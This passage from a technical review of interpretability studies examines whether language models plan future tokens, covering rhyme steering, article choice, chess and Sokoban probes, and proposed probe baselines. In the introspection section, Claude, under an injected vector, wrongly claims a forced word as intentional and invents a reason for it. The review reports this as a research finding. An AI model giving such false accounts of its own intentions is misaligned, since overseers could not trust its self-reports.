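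The "accountant" feature might raise the score for "an" directly, without the model working back from the noun. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by changing the feature while holding the model's other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so most of the influence passes through other features, including some that promote the article.

This is good evidence for both conditions over a very short distance, since the planned noun comes directly after the article. The same researchers found much less backward planning in couplets, where a plan would have to last for most of a line. They had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 first lines, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels counted as rhymes.

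Researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of a poem's first line and boosted those for another sound. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words in the middle of the next line changed too.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the words written under steering prepared for the new rhyme. They removed the last word from the original and steered lines, then steered the models towards the new rhyme while they finished both. If the steered line had prepared for that rhyme, the models should have produced it more often there, but they produced it about equally often after either line. When the models finished the steered lines without further steering, they returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

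The features involved suggest how a model can rhyme without planning the whole line. It begins the second line with little preparation. Near the end of that line, features that mark the approaching line break cause the model to attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound. This fits the late activity of the two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B.

A few couplets contained a more local plan, such as a feature for "night" that became active before the model wrote "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features in simple children's stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a suitable phrase around the word. The effect depended on how strongly they boosted the feature, and few outputs were coherent, contained the word and led up to it.

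### Planning and improvisation in one small model

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* describes a search for planning that doesn't fix the distance to the planned word in advance. It requires a feature that promotes a particular future token. Suppressing that feature at an earlier position must remove the future token from the output and change both the next token and at least one word in between. If the feature affects the token only immediately before the model writes it, the model is improvising.

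The study gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met the criteria for planning. The features that promoted "habit" mattered only at the last step, where clues about sound and compulsive behaviour ("had to grab") came together. Haiku and Gemma-2-2B both completed the rhyme, but apparently by different methods.

The same search on 60 programming tasks that the model could solve found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11. In one planning case, the model used the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$ to compute a tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid. A feature for the later "2" was active before the model opened the first bracket, and suppressing that feature made the model write an incorrect recursive function instead.

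Most tasks received neither label. The study excludes cases where the future token already appears in the prompt, because the model might only be attending to it there. It also excludes cases where suppression produces nonsense, because the token could be missing due to damage to the model rather than the loss of a plan.

The requirement that the future token disappears can be met even if the model had not planned that token, because changing one word in free generation can change the rest of the text. For example, once the model has started a recursive function, the "2" from the formula no longer belongs in the code, whether or not the model had planned that digit. The criteria partly guard against this by requiring the suppressed feature to promote the missing token. A further check would be to suppress unrelated features that change the next token equally often and count how often the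 future token disappears.

### Why the studies disagree

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism", present in models with as few as one billion parameters, but Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in models with 14 billion. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the teams changed and what they counted as success.

| Experiment | Target | What the researchers changed | Effect on the target | Did the earlier words prepare for it? |
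|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, 25 poems | A word | Word features at the newline | Injected word in 70% of cases | Yes in some examples |
| 23 open models, couplets | A rhyme family | State at the last word or newline | New rhyme about as often as normal rhyming in most models | Yes, by the regeneration test |
| Qwen-3, couplets | A rhyme sound | Sound features at the end of the first line | New rhyme about 40% of the time in larger models | No clear sign |
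| Gemma-3-27B, couplets | A rhyme family | State at the newline | Other rhyme in 63% of samples | Not tested |
| Gemma-2-2B, carrot couplet | A word | Features for "habit" | Effect only at the last step | No |

A rhyme family is easier to find in a hidden state than a planned word, because the prompt already determines the rhyme and any model that rhymes has to carry the sound from one line to the next. Steering the rhyme family therefore shows that the model uses a constraint it has read. The prompt leaves open the choice between "rabbit" and "habit", so changing one to the other comes closer to changing an intention.

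Similar data can support opposite conclusions because the papers differ on where steering must work. Maar and colleagues accept an effect at either the last word or the newline, and steering works at one or both positions in every model. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui also found that steering at the newline worked in Gemma 3 27B and failed in the other models they tested, but they require an effect there, so they consider this kind of planning site unusual.

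The standards for backward planning also differ. In the regeneration test, the second line is the only clue to the missing rhyme, so even slight preparation can raise the score. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line, whose rhyme information may have outweighed a slight hint from the second. Both results could be correct if the words in the second line slightly favour the rhyme but the model relies mainly on looking back at the first.

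The two teams also disagree about the choice between "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues asked questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart" and steered 23 models from one noun to the other at the question mark. The choice of article shifted in all of them. However, their steering vector is the difference between questions that call for "an eye" and those that call for "a heart", so it may carry information about the article as well as the noun. A shift under steering is also easier to achieve than a correct choice of "an" without steering, which the smallest Qwen-3 models never made.

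Some of the variation probably reflects real differences between models. Measures of planning generally rise with model size, and Maar and colleagues found higher scores after instruction tuning. In the programming study, the base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 tasks that the tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 that the tuned version had planned. The base model still planned in many cases, but sometimes for the wrong token.

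Hanna and Ameisen suggest, following Bachmann and Nagarajan, that teacher forcing does little to train models to plan. If a model fails to prepare for "accountant" during training, the text still supplies "an", and the model can then predict the noun. Training on the model's own output, as in some reinforcement learning, would make it continue from its mistakes, which might encourage planning. Hanna and Ameisen didn't compare the two kinds of training in their experiments.

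### Words that the model didn't choose

Researchers can also put a word into a model's reply and ask the model whether the word was intentional. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2025, Lindsey (2026) tested whether the answers of Anthropic's Claude models depend on their earlier hidden states.

Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but forced the reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread". This is called prefilling, and it works like teacher forcing for part of a conversation. When Lindsey then asked the model whether it had meant to say the word, it typically said the word was an accident.

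In the altered version, Lindsey added a vector for "bread" to the hidden states at the sentence preceding the forced reply. The vector came from the model's state just before it answered a request to talk about bread. With the vector added, the model tended to accept the word as intended, and it invented a reason for having thought of it. In one example, it then recognised that its reason was bizarre and backed away from it.

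Lindsey repeated the test with 50 sentence-word pairs and measured how often the model called the word accidental. Adding the matching vector to Claude Opus 4.1 significantly reduced this rate within a range of layers. Lindsey used vectors for random other words to control for the effect of any disturbance. Adding the matching vector after the forced word, while the model was reading the question about it, didn't have a similar effect.

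The reductions were largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many of the other Claude models. These comparisons use the best layer and vector strength for each model. Lindsey plots the rates instead of giving one overall success rate. The study's figure of about 20% comes from a different task, in which Opus 4.1 had to detect and name a concept that Lindsey had injected. Opus 4.1 never reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

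The prefilling results suggest that the model consults its earlier states when it judges whether it meant a word. Changing those states should have mattered less if the model had only reread the conversation and worked out what it would have said. But the model also rereads through the altered states, so the vector could make the sentence seem to be about bread, and "bread" a plausible reply, without the model checking any record of an intention. Lindsey tested whether the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure that the vector hadn't overwritten the text, but a model could pass that test and still have a changed impression of the topic.

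The vector affected the model's answer most when injected slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1's layers. It was ineffective about two-thirds of the way through, where the model could most easily name injected concepts. The state that influences the judgement "I meant to say that" may therefore differ from the state that best lets the model report the word.

The model's new answer is also false, because Lindsey supplied "bread" and the model didn't choose it. The experiment is evidence that statements about intention can depend on earlier internal states, but also shows that changing those states can produce a false claim of intention. Lindsey stresses that such abilities are highly unreliable and usually fail.

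Later work has focused on whether models notice injected concepts rather than forced words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues) reports moderate detection rates with no false positives, and concludes that the ability comes largely from post-training. Lederman and Mahowald (*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, 2026) replicated the detection test in large open models. Those models could notice that something was unusual even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and they often named a common, concrete concept instead of the injected one. Likewise, a model that calls a forced word an accident might sense only that something was odd, without any access to the word it would have written.

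## Which target answers which question, and how should the two be compared?

The right target for a probe depends on what the researcher wants to know. This table pairs five questions with the targets that suit them.

| Question | Target |
|---|---|
| What can a reader foresee from the text so far? | Corpus token |
| What will the model write under given settings? | Own continuation, generated with those settings |
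| What might the model write? | Many sampled continuations of each prefix |
| What would the model predict at a later point in the text, once it had read that far? | Teacher-forced prediction |
| What does the model intend to write? | Own continuation, generated with and without a change to the hidden state |

The decoding settings matter because a probe trained on greedy continuations may forecast badly for a chatbot that samples. Testing forecasts of what the model might write also requires a score that evaluates the probe's probabilities. If the fourth word is "coffee" in 60 of 100 samples and "juice" in 30, a good probe gives them probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.3. Simple accuracy depends only on the top guess, so it doesn't measure whether the 0.3 is right.

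The difference between the targets is easier to see in board games than in prose, because a position often has a single right move and a player may choose a different one.

### Right moves and chosen moves in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) probes the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, without the full engine's search. The policy network is a transformer that takes one board position as input and gives a probability to each legal move. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own hidden state.

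The target was the third move in the best line of play, which is the player's second move, made after the opponent's reply. To predict where that move would land, the probe compared the hidden state at the first move's destination square with the state at every other square. Its accuracy peaked at 92%. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a randomly initialised copy of the network, so the probe wasn't computing the answer by itself.

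Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with one winning line, and kept about 22,500. They discarded a puzzle if a much smaller network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%, which removed many positions that simple rules of thumb could solve. They also kept only puzzles where the smaller network gave the opponent's reply a probability of at least 50%, because no probe could predict the third move well if the reply were unpredictable.

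Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles in which Leela's network gave each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50%. The correct first move is therefore always the network's own choice, and the correct third move is the one it would choose on reaching that position. So the probe's 92% accuracy doesn't show whether it detects the best move or the move the network is going to make.

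"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" leaves out the puzzles that Leela fails because look-ahead along some other line would be hard to demonstrate without knowing the line. A researcher could get such a line by letting the network play both sides from the puzzle's starting position, then score the probe against those moves.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of the same network favours the right first move but the final output favours another. Probes still recovered the third move of the right line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on puzzles the network solves. Probes on a randomly initialised network also did worse on the unsolved puzzles, so the puzzles themselves may account for some of the difference.

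The network doesn't play the right line in these puzzles, so the probe's target is closer to a teacher-forced prediction than to a forecast of the network's behaviour. Sandmann and colleagues kept only puzzles in which the network gives each of the player's later moves more than 50% probability once the earlier correct moves have been played for it. A hidden state can therefore contain a good continuation that the network won't choose, and scoring the probe against the network's own line would count a correct reading of that continuation as an error.

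The network could use that information, since steering it to give less weight to the opponent's threats made it solve 71.7% of these puzzles. The hidden states may also encode the line the network would actually play, and a probe trained on that line could test this.

A hidden state may also encode several possible continuations, as in the path-finding experiments. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that Leela's network processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves.

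### A Sokoban agent's own later moves

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) took its target entirely from the agent's behaviour. The agent is a recurrent network that learned to play Sokoban by reinforcement learning, without an explicit model of the game. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

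One set of labels recorded, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, or "never" if it wouldn't. A second set recorded the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Nobody can assign these labels until the agent has finished playing, so they correspond to labels taken from a language model's own continuation.

Linear probes with only 160 weights predicted both kinds of label from the agent's internal state at the square, and did so far better than probes given the raw board at the same place. However, the raw-board probes were given only one square or a three-by-three patch, while the agent's state at a square can contain information from the whole board. A network trained to predict the agent's moves from the whole board would have been a stronger baseline.

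Another result is harder to explain by the information on the board. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps before it acted, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation. The probes' predictions improved over those rounds, although the board hadn't changed. A predictor that saw only the board would have made the same prediction each time, so the improvement must come from the agent's computation.

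Bush and colleagues then tested whether the agent uses this information. In levels with a short and a long route, they added the probes' direction vectors to the agent's state to make it take the long route. This worked in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% for random vectors. Making the agent push a box along a longer route worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random vectors.

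Even the agent's own later moves are an imperfect record of its plans. In one example, the decoded plan is at first to move a box to one marked square, and later to move it to another. Scoring against the final moves marks the early reading as wrong, even if it correctly described the agent's plan at the time. The same can happen with text if a model changes its plan partway through a sentence.

### One probe, two targets, four scores

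No published study appears to have trained and tested the same future-token probe on both corpus text and the model's own continuations, so the following design is a proposal. For each prefix, the researcher records the hidden state at the last token, the corpus token $k$ places later, and the token at the same place in the model's own continuation. The researcher then trains one probe on the corpus tokens and an identical one on the model's tokens, and scores each probe against both targets on new documents.

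The two cases used earlier to work out score ceilings show why all four scores are needed. This table gives the scores of the best possible probes two tokens ahead.

| Probe trained on | Scored against | A or B | A, B or B′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus token | Corpus token | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Greedy token | Greedy token | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Corpus token | Greedy token | 1.00 | 0 |
| Greedy token | Corpus token | 0.58 | 0.42 |

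Testing each probe only on its own kind of target would give 0.58 and 1.00 in both cases. Testing each probe on the other's target as well shows that the two probes make the same guess in the A-or-B case and different guesses in the other. To measure the effect of the training target, researchers should compare two probes on the same test target, because scores on different targets also depend on the highest score each target allows.

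Cheng and colleagues' ReDrafter experiment supplies half of this design, because it varied the training target but tested only on the model's output.

Both probes should get the same number of examples and the same kind of label. A corpus provides one token at each position, while a model can also provide a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which can help training. *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports worse results from training on fixed tokens than on a teacher model's probabilities, even when the teacher had written the tokens. A fair comparison would therefore train both probes on single tokens.

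The prefixes have to come from existing text, because a prefix the model wrote has no corpus continuation. If the model wrote "For breakfast she had toast and a cup of" and then continued with "coffee", there is no human author's next word to compare with "coffee". A researcher could ask a person to continue the sentence, but that would create a new corpus with its own style.

Probing studies often include hidden states from text the model has generated, which limits where the two targets can be compared. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) calls this standard practice but uses only the hidden states of the input tokens. A prompt from a dataset of questions and human answers can have both a human continuation and the model's own, while a position halfway through the model's reply has only the model's. At such positions, only the baselines can separate lookahead from ordinary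 predictability.

### Baselines for each target

An n-gram baseline predicts the later token from the last few tokens of the prefix. For a target four places ahead, the researcher counts which tokens appear four places after "and", or after "toast and", in the training examples. Each target needs its own counts, one set from the corpus continuations and one from the model's. Suppose a model writes "coffee" four places after "toast and" three times as often as people do. A baseline fitted to the corpus would give "coffee" too low a probability in the model's continuations, so the probe's advantage over the baseline would partly reflect a pattern that simple counting could have captured.

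Ma and Rui's token-frequency baseline follows this principle but ignores the prefix. Pal and colleagues fitted their bigram baseline to the corpus, although their target was GPT-J's output.

A stronger test compares the probe with a text-only predictor, a separate network trained on the same targets. Its input is the whole prefix, without the model's hidden states.

The right size for this predictor is hard to choose. A small one may miss patterns that any good reader would notice, which makes the probe look better than it should. A very large one, trained on enough greedy text, could learn to copy the model and predict every token. The probe would then score worse than the predictor even if the hidden state contained a complete plan. Testing several sizes and reporting the smallest one that matches the probe would be more informative than a single comparison.

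### Another model's hidden states

A researcher can also give the same prefix to a different language model and train a probe on its hidden states to predict the first model's output. The second model has learned much about language but has no access to the first model's computation. If its hidden states predict the later word as well as the first model's do, the word was predictable from another capable model's processing of the same text.

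The test can be run even if the two models divide text into different tokens. The prefix should end at a word boundary, and the probe can map the second model's vector to the first model's vocabulary.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used this method for a different target, whether a model's answer will be correct. They tested whether the model's own hidden state at the end of a question predicts this better than other models' hidden states do. On the full test sets, two of the three models they studied had no advantage in predicting their own correctness. The third, Gemma 2 9B, had a small advantage on factual questions, but its hidden states were also unusually good at predicting whether the other models would be right.

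The models may have tied because they have no private information about whether they will be right. Alternatively, each may have such information, but it also predicts the others' success because the models tend to succeed on the same questions. Their success or failure matched on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones.

Ashuach and colleagues therefore scored the probes separately on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now predicted its correctness better than other models' hidden states did, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was small, closing about 5% of the distance between the best other model's score and a perfect one. It was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from recalling facts. They found no advantage in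 mathematics.

They trained the probes on all the questions and made this selection only for testing. On the selected questions, one model is right exactly when the other is wrong, so a probe trained only on them could estimate whether the other model would succeed and predict the opposite. It makes sense to do the same for future tokens, although the problem is milder because knowing one model's word rules out only one candidate for the other's.

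*Would this change your answer?* (2026) compared models instead of probes. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each learned to judge claims about their own behaviour and about the other model's. Neither predicted itself better than the other model predicted it. Given Ashuach and colleagues' result, such a tie is hard to interpret unless one separately scores the cases where the two models behave differently.

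A tie doesn't rule out lookahead either. Two models that read the first line of a couplet might both prepare the word "rabbit", and each one's hidden states would then predict the other's rhyme.

### Where the text and the model disagree

The same separation helps when comparing corpus tokens with the model's own tokens. Where the two targets differ, a probe can't be right about both. In this invented example, a probe makes predictions at 1,000 positions.

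| Positions | Number | Probe names the model's token | Probe names the corpus token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and model agree | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Text and model disagree | 400 | 80 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 380 (38%) | 320 (32%) |

Where the model's token and the corpus token differ, the probe predicts the model's token 20% of the time, the corpus token 5% of the time, and neither at the remaining 300 positions. The totals of 38% and 32% alone would make the two targets look almost equally easy to predict.

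The 600 agreeing positions add the same amount to both totals, which makes the totals look more alike. If the text and the model agreed at 900 positions and the probe's success rates stayed the same, the totals would be 47% and 45.5%, and the gap would shrink from 6 points to 1.5. The agreement rate, which depends on the text and the distance, should therefore appear alongside the scores.

The split of 80 against 20 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the probe were equally likely to predict either token, this split would be six standard deviations from the expected 50–50. Positions in the same document aren't independent, though, so a proper test would resample whole documents.

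The result shows that where the model's output and the text differ, this probe's guesses follow the output more closely, but not that the hidden state contains the model's choice of a later word. With greedy decoding, selecting the positions where the two disagree can favour the model's token. In the A-or-B case, the greedy token is always C and the text has D 42% of the time, so they disagree exactly where the text has D. A predictor that always guesses C, the most likely token, would match the model at all of these positions and the text at none, without using any hidden state.

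Sampling at temperature 1 removes this bias. If the model's probabilities match the text's, the corpus token $X_k$ and the sampled token $Y_k$ are independent draws from the same distribution, so exchanging them changes nothing. For any probe $f$ that reads the hidden state $H$,

$$P(f(H)=Y_k,\; X_k\neq Y_k) = P(f(H)=X_k,\; X_k\neq Y_k)$$

The probe should then predict each token equally often at the disagreement positions. An 80/20 split would mean that the model's distribution differs from the text's and the probe's predictions reflect the difference. That difference could still be as simple as a word the model overuses.

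The baselines can narrow the explanation further. Suppose all the predictors train on the model's own tokens and get these invented results at the same 400 positions:

| Predictor | Times it names the model's token |
|---|---|
| N-gram baseline | 25 |
| Text-only predictor | 50 |
| Another model's hidden states | 60 |
| This model's hidden states | 80 |

Most of the probe's correct predictions could then be made without access to this model. The probe beats the best baseline by 20 positions, or 5 percentage points. If a probe on the other model's hidden states had also predicted the token correctly 80 times, the experiment would give no evidence of information specific to this model.

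The remaining lead could come from lookahead or only from breadcrumbs. The positions that produce it are good places for a patching or steering experiment, because the model is about to write a word that the corpus author didn't write and the baselines didn't predict.
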